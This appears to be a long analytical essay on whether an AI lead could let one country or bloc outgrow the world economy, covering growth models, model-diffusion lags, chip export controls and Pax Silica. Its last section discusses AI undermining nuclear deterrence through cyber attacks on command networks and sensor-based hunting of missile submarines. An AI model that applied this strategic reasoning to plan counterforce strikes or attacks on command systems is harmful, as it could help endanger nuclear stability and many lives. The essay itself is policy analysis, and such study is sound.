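In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers whether economic growth alone could give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The country would grow faster than everyone else until it produced more than 99% of world output, without having to attack anyone or break any international rule. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative, and he leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

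### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries' output has doubled roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same constant percentage rate, and one economy is eight times the size of the other, it will still be eight times the size a century later.

Growth has not kept accelerating partly because a country can spend its output on more machines but cannot buy more workers. Extra machines add less and less output when the number of workers stays the same. AI that could do all human work, including physical work through robots, would remove this limit. A country could buy chips and robots, use them to produce more, and spend the proceeds on still more chips and robots. If some of the new AI workers did research, each round of investment would be more productive than the last. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises over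 time.

Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k determines how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. In this equation, the growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 units of output, do not trade or share technology, and both have a k of 0.0005 a year.

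| Year | Larger bloc's output (growth rate) | Smaller bloc's output (growth rate) | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 (3%) | 40 (2%) | 60% |
| 25 | 240 (12%) | 80 (4%) | 75% |
| 30 | 600 (30%) | 100 (5%) | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 (300%) | 118 (6%) | 98% |

The smaller bloc takes about 17 years to grow from 40 units to the larger bloc's starting 60, and it stays 17 years behind throughout. By year 33, the smaller bloc has 118 units and the larger has 6,000.

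This value of k is only an illustration, and another would change the dates but not the pattern. The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output four months after year 33, which is impossible. Shortages of energy, land or materials would slow growth well before then. But Davidson estimates that the larger bloc's output would only have to double every couple of years for it to dominate, and thinks that very advanced technology might allow output to double in weeks.

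### Doubts about the acceleration

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate much, even with AI as capable as people. Most published forecasts are for less capable AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, lists several. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years, and Goldman Sachs expects a 7% rise in world output. One of the highest forecasts is a rise of 20% to 45% over ten years, but even 45% would add less than four percentage points a year to growth.

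These forecasts all assume that AI replaces only some human labour. The Council cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year, doubling in less than two years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many workers AI will be able to replace. The rest is about whether other shortages, such as of electricity or minerals, would then limit growth.

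Evidence from 2026 gives little sign that the acceleration has begun. In March, Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, said that generative AI's effects on productivity had hardly started to appear, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *AI's Economic Winners*. Davidson's argument depends on robots as much as on software, and robots are further behind. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts their success rate in real-world tasks at 12%.

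### Trading partners and suppliers

The two blocs in the example are isolated, but real countries trade. Trade spreads growth among them, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the others, with 75%, would grow faster. With the same equation and k, the US share would fall to about 3% in 25 years. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

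Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass that mark if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold with industrialisation, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This comparison is generous, because Britain's rise from 1% to 8% took four centuries, and a country that already has a quarter of world output has far less room to expand.

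An alliance could more easily produce over half of world output. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%. Other allies would add to this, but without them the bloc would fall below half if even Australia left.

Dependence on foreign suppliers could also hold a leading country back, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips require specialised work in several countries. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten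 to withdraw to get better terms.

The losses might not be equal, however, so a bloc's share of world output is a poor guide to how well it would manage alone. If a break in trade cut the larger bloc in the example from 60 units to 35 and left the smaller one at 40, the smaller bloc would then grow faster. CFR points out that the US chip designer Nvidia relies heavily on critical minerals from China, which also generates twice as much electricity as the United States.

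### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the most serious objection to be technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to others by trade, copying, publication or theft. Followers can grow faster than the leader because they can adopt what already works instead of having to discover it. This is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century.

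AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on US companies' training methods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model performed better with more computing time per answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

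A government that wanted to stop its AI from building up industry abroad would have to ban its companies from making many profitable sales. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines US AI systems showing workers in Germany how to make robots in existing German factories. If several US companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profits. Whoever kept the profits, the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation of robots there. A ban on such sales would raise the US share of future output but make the United States poorer in the short term.

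Copying might still come too late. Suppose a follower takes six months to reproduce a new robot. If the leader's economy doubles every year, it grows by about 40% in that time. If it doubles every month, it grows 64-fold, and the copied robot is probably obsolete. Followers with AI almost as good as the leader's could copy much faster, so the outcome depends heavily on how far behind their AI is.

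Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. An alliance might do this to authoritarian states by extending existing export controls on AI chips, and a China-led bloc might do the same to its rivals. The alliance's members would have to accept the risk that some of them later broke away and outgrew the rest.

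A small group that had used AI to seize power in the leading country might also try to turn that country's AI lead into economic dominance, since it could stop companies from selling technology abroad. Its control at home would then help the country gain power over other states.

### Resources in space

Davidson separately discusses resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest could have an economy far larger than any possible on Earth, provided it did not run out of materials.

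This would not necessarily turn a modest lead into dominance. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if its rivals saw the danger and hurried to claim their own. It would get a larger share only if the first country to arrive could keep the others out, and Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

Space could, however, make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a country reached 90% of world output because its technology was better. Once it had little left to discover, other countries would gradually catch up. But if it had meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's resources, the others combined would have only a ninth as many resources, even with equal technology. This argument is much more speculative than the one about growth on Earth, since it depends on both a huge space industry and rivals failing to stop the leader.

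### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a good test of diffusion because anyone with enough compute can run them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how long they take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI also compares Chinese models with American ones.

| Comparison | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, October 2025 | 3 months |
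| Open-weight behind closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models in cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese behind US models since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated that open models' general lag of four months is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That estimate may be too low, because *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. But open-weight models have also become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming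 tasks behind the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue.

A lag also measures only how long ago a closed model reached the follower's present level. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already scored 60, and the comparison could not show how long GLM's developers would need to reach that score. Such comparisons also exclude models that companies use internally before releasing them.

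Researchers disagree about whether China is behind. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the performance gap "effectively closed", according to MeriTalk. The Index found that the best US model was 2.7% ahead in March and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. By Epoch AI's index, US companies have built every leading model since 2023. The two indexes use different measures, and a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. Both results suggest a gap of months, or a little over a year at its widest.

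The economic value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast the economy grows. If the follower's whole economy were seven months behind on the same path, the leader would be less than 2% richer with growth of 3% a year, about 50% richer if output doubled every year, and 128 times as rich if it doubled every month. Davidson expected machines and buildings to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the present lead would be valuable but far from enough for economic dominance. The lead could grow if AI took over AI research and sped up the leader's progress.

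Davidson applies similar arithmetic to a single company. Suppose it owned $1 trillion of machines and other physical capital and had nine months before rivals matched its AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He considers this unlikely, though he later raised his estimate of the likelihood because the company's AI might be far better than humans by then.

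### Compute, money and users

The United States has a much larger lead in resources than in models. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, it had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though this figure is uncertain because the underlying data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's large clusters of AI chips. Private AI investment in 2025 was about 23 times as large in the United States ($285.9 billion) as in China ($12.4 billion), according to The Next Web (2026). But private investment leaves out much of what China spends. The Council cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI in 2025, more than four times the private figure.

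Among companies, too, much greater US spending has so far produced a fairly short lead, as one would expect if diffusion is strong. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Zhipu's GLM models trail the best closed models by months. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, says China can innovate near the frontier with so little compute partly because its companies publish their models, which others then improve.

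AI use is spread even more widely. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, and CFR notes that the United States ranked only 24th. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which had invested in fast internet and digital training, were among the leaders. CFR concludes that the countries with the best models will not necessarily gain the most from them.

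Poor countries have much less reason for optimism. The Council cites a World Bank study in which middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1%, partly because they lack electricity. AI could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor countries even if no single bloc outgrew the rest.

### The White House and a second Great Divergence

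In January 2026, the US Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence, like the one in which industrialising nations grew much richer than the rest of the world. It ranked the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, followed by China and then the European Union. It also described the Trump administration's policies as groundwork for "American AI dominance".

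The Council does not endorse Davidson's scenario. It sets aside AI that could do everything people can, and it calls the economic effects of more limited AI uncertain. It also has a political interest in presenting the administration's policies as successful. Some of its evidence weighs against divergence, such as a Microsoft estimate that the best Israeli model was only 11 months behind the best American one.

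One of the Council's arguments for large gains is also weak. AI-related investment added 1.3% to US output at an annual rate in the first half of 2025, which the Council takes as a sign that the lowest forecasts are wrong. But building a data centre adds to output during construction even if the centre never makes anyone more productive.

The administration's strategy also conflicts with what Davidson thinks outgrowing the world would require. The administration seeks dominance partly by exporting technology, and the Council highlights the European Union's commitment to buy $40 billion of US AI chips. These sales earn money and may make buyers dependent on US suppliers, but they also give buyers the means to keep their own economies growing.

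## Drawing other states into a bloc through chips and models

When a country depends on foreign AI chips, the seller's government can threaten to cut off the supply. In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how governments turn such dependence into influence. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut off an opponent, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under US and European pressure.

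AI has similar hubs. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, a few US cloud companies rent them out, and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their closed models. If a government blocks a shipment of chips, the buyer still has the chips it already received, but a cloud company or model developer can end a customer's access the same day. These companies can also see how customers use their services.

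Threatening to cut off a country's chip supply can make later threats less effective, because the country may respond by developing a substitute. Suppose a country would lose 40 units of output if its supplier stopped selling it chips, and could avoid the loss by spending 6 units on a domestic substitute. The substitute is worth building if the chance of a cut-off is above 15%, since 15% of 40 is 6. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is only 2 units, so the country keeps importing and remains vulnerable. If a threat convinces it that the chance is 25%, the expected loss rises to 10 units and it starts to build the substitute. The supplier can discourage this by also withholding the machines needed to make chips. If that raises the cost of the substitute to 20 units, the country will build it only if it thinks a cut-off is more than 50% likely.

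### What China won with rare earths

China has a near-monopoly on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and in October it announced much wider controls. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce at the end of that month. According to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示*, a Japanese-language report on their later talks, the United States agreed to cut tariffs, while China agreed to ease its rare-earth controls and buy more US farm products. The White House also said it would suspend for a year a rule extending US export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms.

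China's control of minerals therefore probably helped it win relief from a US control on technology. It is hard to say how much, because the deal also covered farm products and other disputes. China did not win free access to advanced chips. The United States tightened its chip controls again in November 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

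The United States may have gained less than it expected. CNN cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level before the controls. China may still be holding back licences, or US buyers may have found other suppliers, which would weaken China's next threat.

### The terms of chip sales

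The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review. Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include enough supply for US customers, testing by an independent US laboratory and checks on who will use the chips remotely. BIS can still refuse any application, so Chinese buyers cannot be sure of future shipments.

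As A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting restricted chips in data centres outside China, including in Southeast Asia. A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The same requirement covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo.

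The rule also applies to chips that a foreign data centre already owns. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner needs authorisation if it later starts renting those chips to Chinese companies above the limit. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers. This could produce a panopticon effect, since US officials could learn who uses computing power in data centres that no American owns.

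The rule also puts pressure on other governments. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, and BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with US officials. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This may have been a concession to the United States, although Malaysia has its own reasons to monitor electricity use.

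### What Pax Silica's members have signed

The United States also offers rewards for cooperation. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a grouping meant to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to data centres. The first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Later members include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the European Union (EU). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean also reports criticism that the grouping is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

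In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members state beliefs and intentions, such as reducing "excessive dependencies" and trying to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no deadlines, budgets or penalties. Ten members went slightly further in the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, and resolved to set up working groups. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), the five groups were still only proposed, and officials were discussing what they could deliver within six months.

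The funding is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of a planned $250 million fund Congress had approved or the State Department had spent. The State Department also invited bids for the Silicon Highway, a system that would use AI to check cargo, starting in Panama. It offered up to $50 million, but the public listing showed total funding of $0. The system could help the United States and its partners track chips by combining cargo manifests with customs and shipping records.

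| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Signed by about 25 members | General intentions |
| AI Opportunity statement | Signed by 35 countries | Support for regulation that favours innovation |
| San Francisco Declaration | Signed by ten members | Shared definitions and a plan for working groups |
| Pax Silica Fund | Announced by the United States | None shown |
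| Silicon Highway | Bids closed in August; no confirmed award | None shown |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force | Licences, customer checks and possible penalties |

The only measure in the table with clear legal force is one the United States adopted alone.

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a separate programme to support exports of complete AI systems, with a group of companies supplying the chips, models and applications together. Federal agencies can help with loans and diplomacy. A buyer gets a working system quickly but may then depend on US companies for every part of it.

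### China's offers

China's open-weight models give it less power to cut users off. A government that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, and the developer cannot see what it is used for. Users who want improvements still depend on the developer to publish the next version, and China could stop its companies from doing so. The models may also spread Beijing's political views through their answers.

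Buyers of networks and data centres become more dependent on the seller because they need spare parts, updates and repairs. Chinese companies such as Huawei sell this infrastructure in many countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes US concern about India's reliance on Chinese technology and about the UAE's work with China on AI. But China's shortage of advanced chips limits how much computing power its companies can offer abroad.

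China is also seeking influence over international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. Developing countries that Pax Silica leaves out might value membership, though it would not by itself give them chips. A headquarters in Shanghai could also give China more influence over the organization's agenda.

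### Choices for middle powers

Countries with advanced industries but no leading AI developer have to decide how much dependence to accept. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that most countries without their own frontier models would by default bear AI's risks and get few of its benefits. He prefers that US allies join a common supply chain, in which the United States builds the models and its allies provide machinery, factories and data centres.

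Leicht suggests that a country secure access to US models by helping a US developer build a large data centre within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise to sell its models there whenever it sells them in the United States. Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, because the government might reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute. In December 2025, he says, US negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. But companies can also back out. OpenAI later withdrew from a British data-centre plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

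Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, objected that companies would be powerless if the US government ordered them to cut off foreign customers. Leicht replied that the government would have little security reason to ban a model abroad while any US business could buy it, and that companies with data centres overseas would lobby for exceptions. His reply is plausible if the government acts only for security reasons, but the dispute over food standards suggests the government may use access to win other concessions. Leicht accepts that for more restricted models, such as those in Project Glasswing, allies would also have to meet US security standards and limit their ties to China.

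Joining also has drawbacks at home. Data centres need land and electricity, and a government may have to relax its planning rules to build them fast enough. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports mass protests in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Signatories of the AI Opportunity statement have also committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026).

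Several countries could build a frontier model together, which would give them the most independence. Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, less than half of US private investment in AI in 2025. The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and, at first, US programming tools, so the United States could obstruct it. Leicht doubts any finance ministry would pay for it without a plan to recover the money. But he considers the project the only certain protection if the best models become as important as some people expect.

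Countries could instead use bottlenecks they control, such as ASML's machines or South Korean memory chips, and threaten to restrict supply if they lost access to AI. The threat would work best if the United States had no alternative. Even ASML is vulnerable to retaliation, because its light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego. Keeping a bottleneck also means refusing some foreign offers for valuable factories and paying to modernise them. Otherwise the United States may build its own factories.

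Open-weight models are the cheapest choice, and in early 2026 they were only about four months behind the best closed models. Leicht expects the gap to grow as US developers restrict access to the models that others copy. Countries would still need chips to run them. Reed asked why allies should not publish a good model of their own, so that the best open-weight model would not be Chinese. Leicht thought Washington would object, since terrorists and hostile states could get dangerous capabilities within months and US companies would have little time to profit from their lead.

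### Leverage inside the bloc

Singapore, Israel and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day, BIS published its rule on remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and the UAE, with some exceptions. The rule also bars Israeli chip designers from one form of authorisation, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption. In March, the Carnegie Endowment had observed that Pax Silica promised access to AI technology and did not yet attach a licensing requirement.

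The exceptions favour US companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says qualifying companies with US headquarters can receive chips in Singapore without the new licence if the exporter reports the transaction. A Singaporean competitor would need the licence. US companies may therefore come to own more of Southeast Asia's computing power, which Washington could control through them.

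Chip designers in Taiwan and in country groups that include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands can still qualify for the authorisation closed to Israeli companies. These economies supply parts or machines that the United States would struggle to replace, which may explain why they remain eligible. But their established export controls could also explain it, so their eligibility does not prove that supplying these goods gave them leverage.

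Members can strengthen their position by developing alternatives, since a member that could buy elsewhere would have less to fear from a US threat. The EU joined Pax Silica in June, shortly after the European Commission adopted a package to build up Europe's own chip supply, according to the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). But so far Pax Silica gives members no vote on US licences, and the United States can change their access to chips without their consent.

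Inside the United States, the licensing system gives much of this power to the executive. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work on the November rule, which took effect without a new vote in Congress and before the public comment period ended. Member governments may also gain power over their own citizens, for example by using the chips they receive to monitor political opponents. Pax Silica includes both democracies and monarchies, and its declarations set no conditions on domestic surveillance.

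### Whether controls slow a rival

Controls on chips give China a reason to make its own, but those on lithography machines make that harder. The Dutch government, under US pressure, has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. In the earlier example, this restriction is like raising the cost of a substitute from 6 units to 20.

Chinese companies' use of rented US chips suggests that they still lacked good substitutes in 2026. Quartz (2026) also describes concern that Chinese AI companies had acquired advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. Companies would have little reason to use these workarounds if equally good chips were available at home. But the workarounds mean the controls were never complete, so China's progress in AI cannot show how much stricter controls would have slowed it.

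China's drive for self-sufficiency also began before the main AI chip controls. The government set goals for domestic chip production in its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, seven years before the United States broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips. The controls later gave Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a stronger reason to support domestic suppliers.

Supporters of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on US technology. This may be difficult once Beijing expects to be cut off. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. Renewed sales could so give China more computing power without stopping its investment in substitutes.

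Controls may therefore slow China for several years and still make it more self-sufficient in the end. If AI progress accelerated sharply, even a temporary delay could give the United States a large advantage. If progress were slower, China would have time to replace US chips, and the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to threaten to cut them off.

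## Turning an AI lead into military dominance

A bloc that controls the supply of chips can make a rival poorer but still be unable to make it obey. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most, because both can threaten to use nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave these examples in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy argues that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on strength than on which side is willing to run the greater risk of war.

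A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense requires more than winning ordinary wars. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that to provide one, AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the advantage more broadly, as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

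Even far better technology may not be enough for military dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not use its monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked attack. It also lost to much less advanced opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

### Faster and cheaper weapons

AI could enlarge a military lead by taking over much of the research behind new weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do. The paper predicts that once AI can replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will take less than ten years, though progress will speed up less where experiments are slow or expensive.

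Developing weapons requires many physical tests. Suppose a new missile takes ten years to develop, with seven spent on design and analysis and three on building and testing prototypes. If AI made the design and analysis ten times as fast, the total would fall to 3.7 years. Even if AI did that work instantly, building and testing would still take three years.

Lower costs might matter even more than speed. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by about 90% by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. The evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research takes 28% to 48% of their spending and administration 21% to 22%, and most of both is office work. Production takes the other 31% to 51%. If AI made research and administration free but left production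 unchanged, costs would fall by about half to two-thirds, well short of 90%.

Pimpale answers that production costs also include a good deal of office work. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and for tests that prove the device works. A tenfold saving therefore depends on making those tests much cheaper, but a general may not trust a weapon that has worked only in simulation.

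Large weapons also take years to build. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first US Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Such delays would hold back both a leader that wanted a bigger fleet and a defender whose existing submarines had become easy to find.

### Drones in current wars

A bloc that leads in AI could use it to direct huge numbers of cheap drones against foreign armies or its own population, with few soldiers. It would still have to make the airframes, batteries and explosives, bring the drones within range and replace lost drones.

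In current wars, militaries have used AI more to analyse intelligence and select targets, as with the US Maven system and Israel's Lavender, than to fight independently. But in Ukraine, where both armies jam radio links, some drones can keep following a target after losing contact with the operator who chose it.

In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and damaged long-range bombers at their airfields. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken a year and a half to prepare. Ukraine weakened part of a nuclear power's deterrent without a lead in AI, but the operation depended mostly on smuggling and did not damage Russia's missile submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons might one day destroy command posts and nuclear weapons so quickly that the victim could not retaliate.

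### Breaking into military networks

Cyber attacks need much less hardware, and AI has improved at them quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company. With the same computing budget, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8. Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

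However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that can take over an undefended company network might still fail against a military one with staff watching for intruders.

Nuclear command systems are even harder to disable. The US network that detects attacks and sends orders to nuclear forces consists of more than 150 systems, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts. Nuclear states use separate networks with different software, and some of the equipment is not digital. An attacker would have to get into enough of these systems, remain undetected and disable them all at the right moment. It could not rehearse on the real network, because the victim might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a nuclear attack.

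Winter-Levy nevertheless considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. Pimpale doubts that hackers could disable a warning system outright but thinks they might delay it or make its operators distrust what they saw. A few minutes of confusion would help only an attacker ready to destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons in that time.

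Some states have also prepared to retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically after the loss of its leaders.

### Ten submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker could try to defeat this capability by disabling command networks, destroying every weapon before launch, or intercepting the missiles in flight.

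Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals that human analysts would miss in data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale proposes radar satellites to detect the wakes submarines leave on the surface, laser satellites to scan as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find.

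Analysis cannot replace sensors that nobody has built. The United States, for example, does not plan to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation until 2028. Most underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. The defender can also jam signals, sabotage sensors near its coast or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

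The attacker has to find and destroy every submarine at almost the same moment. If it has an independent probability p of destroying each of n submarines, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − pⁿ.

| Submarines at sea | 95% chance of destroying each | 99% chance of destroying each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% chance of a survivor | 10% chance of a survivor |
| 2 | 10% chance of a survivor | 2% chance of a survivor |

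A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. To be 99% sure of destroying all of ten submarines, an attacker would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

A shared weakness would change the result. Suppose all ten submarines have the same noisy pump, and there is a 95% chance that the attacker's sensors can pick out its sound. The attacker then finds either all ten or none. The chance that at least one submarine survives falls from 40% to 5%, which makes an attack more tempting. But if the attack fails, the defender still has the entire fleet, with up to 2,000 warheads. The defender can reduce this danger by varying its submarines' designs, routes and communications. Likewise, if the attacker's sensors all relied on the same software, one good decoy could fool them all.

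In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, and the table's second row is closer to that case. In peacetime, most submarines are in port, bombers are at their airfields, and Russia and China keep their truck-mounted missiles in garrisons. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the defender's leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a response. But a worried defender could send more of its submarines to sea and disperse its missile trucks without any new technology.

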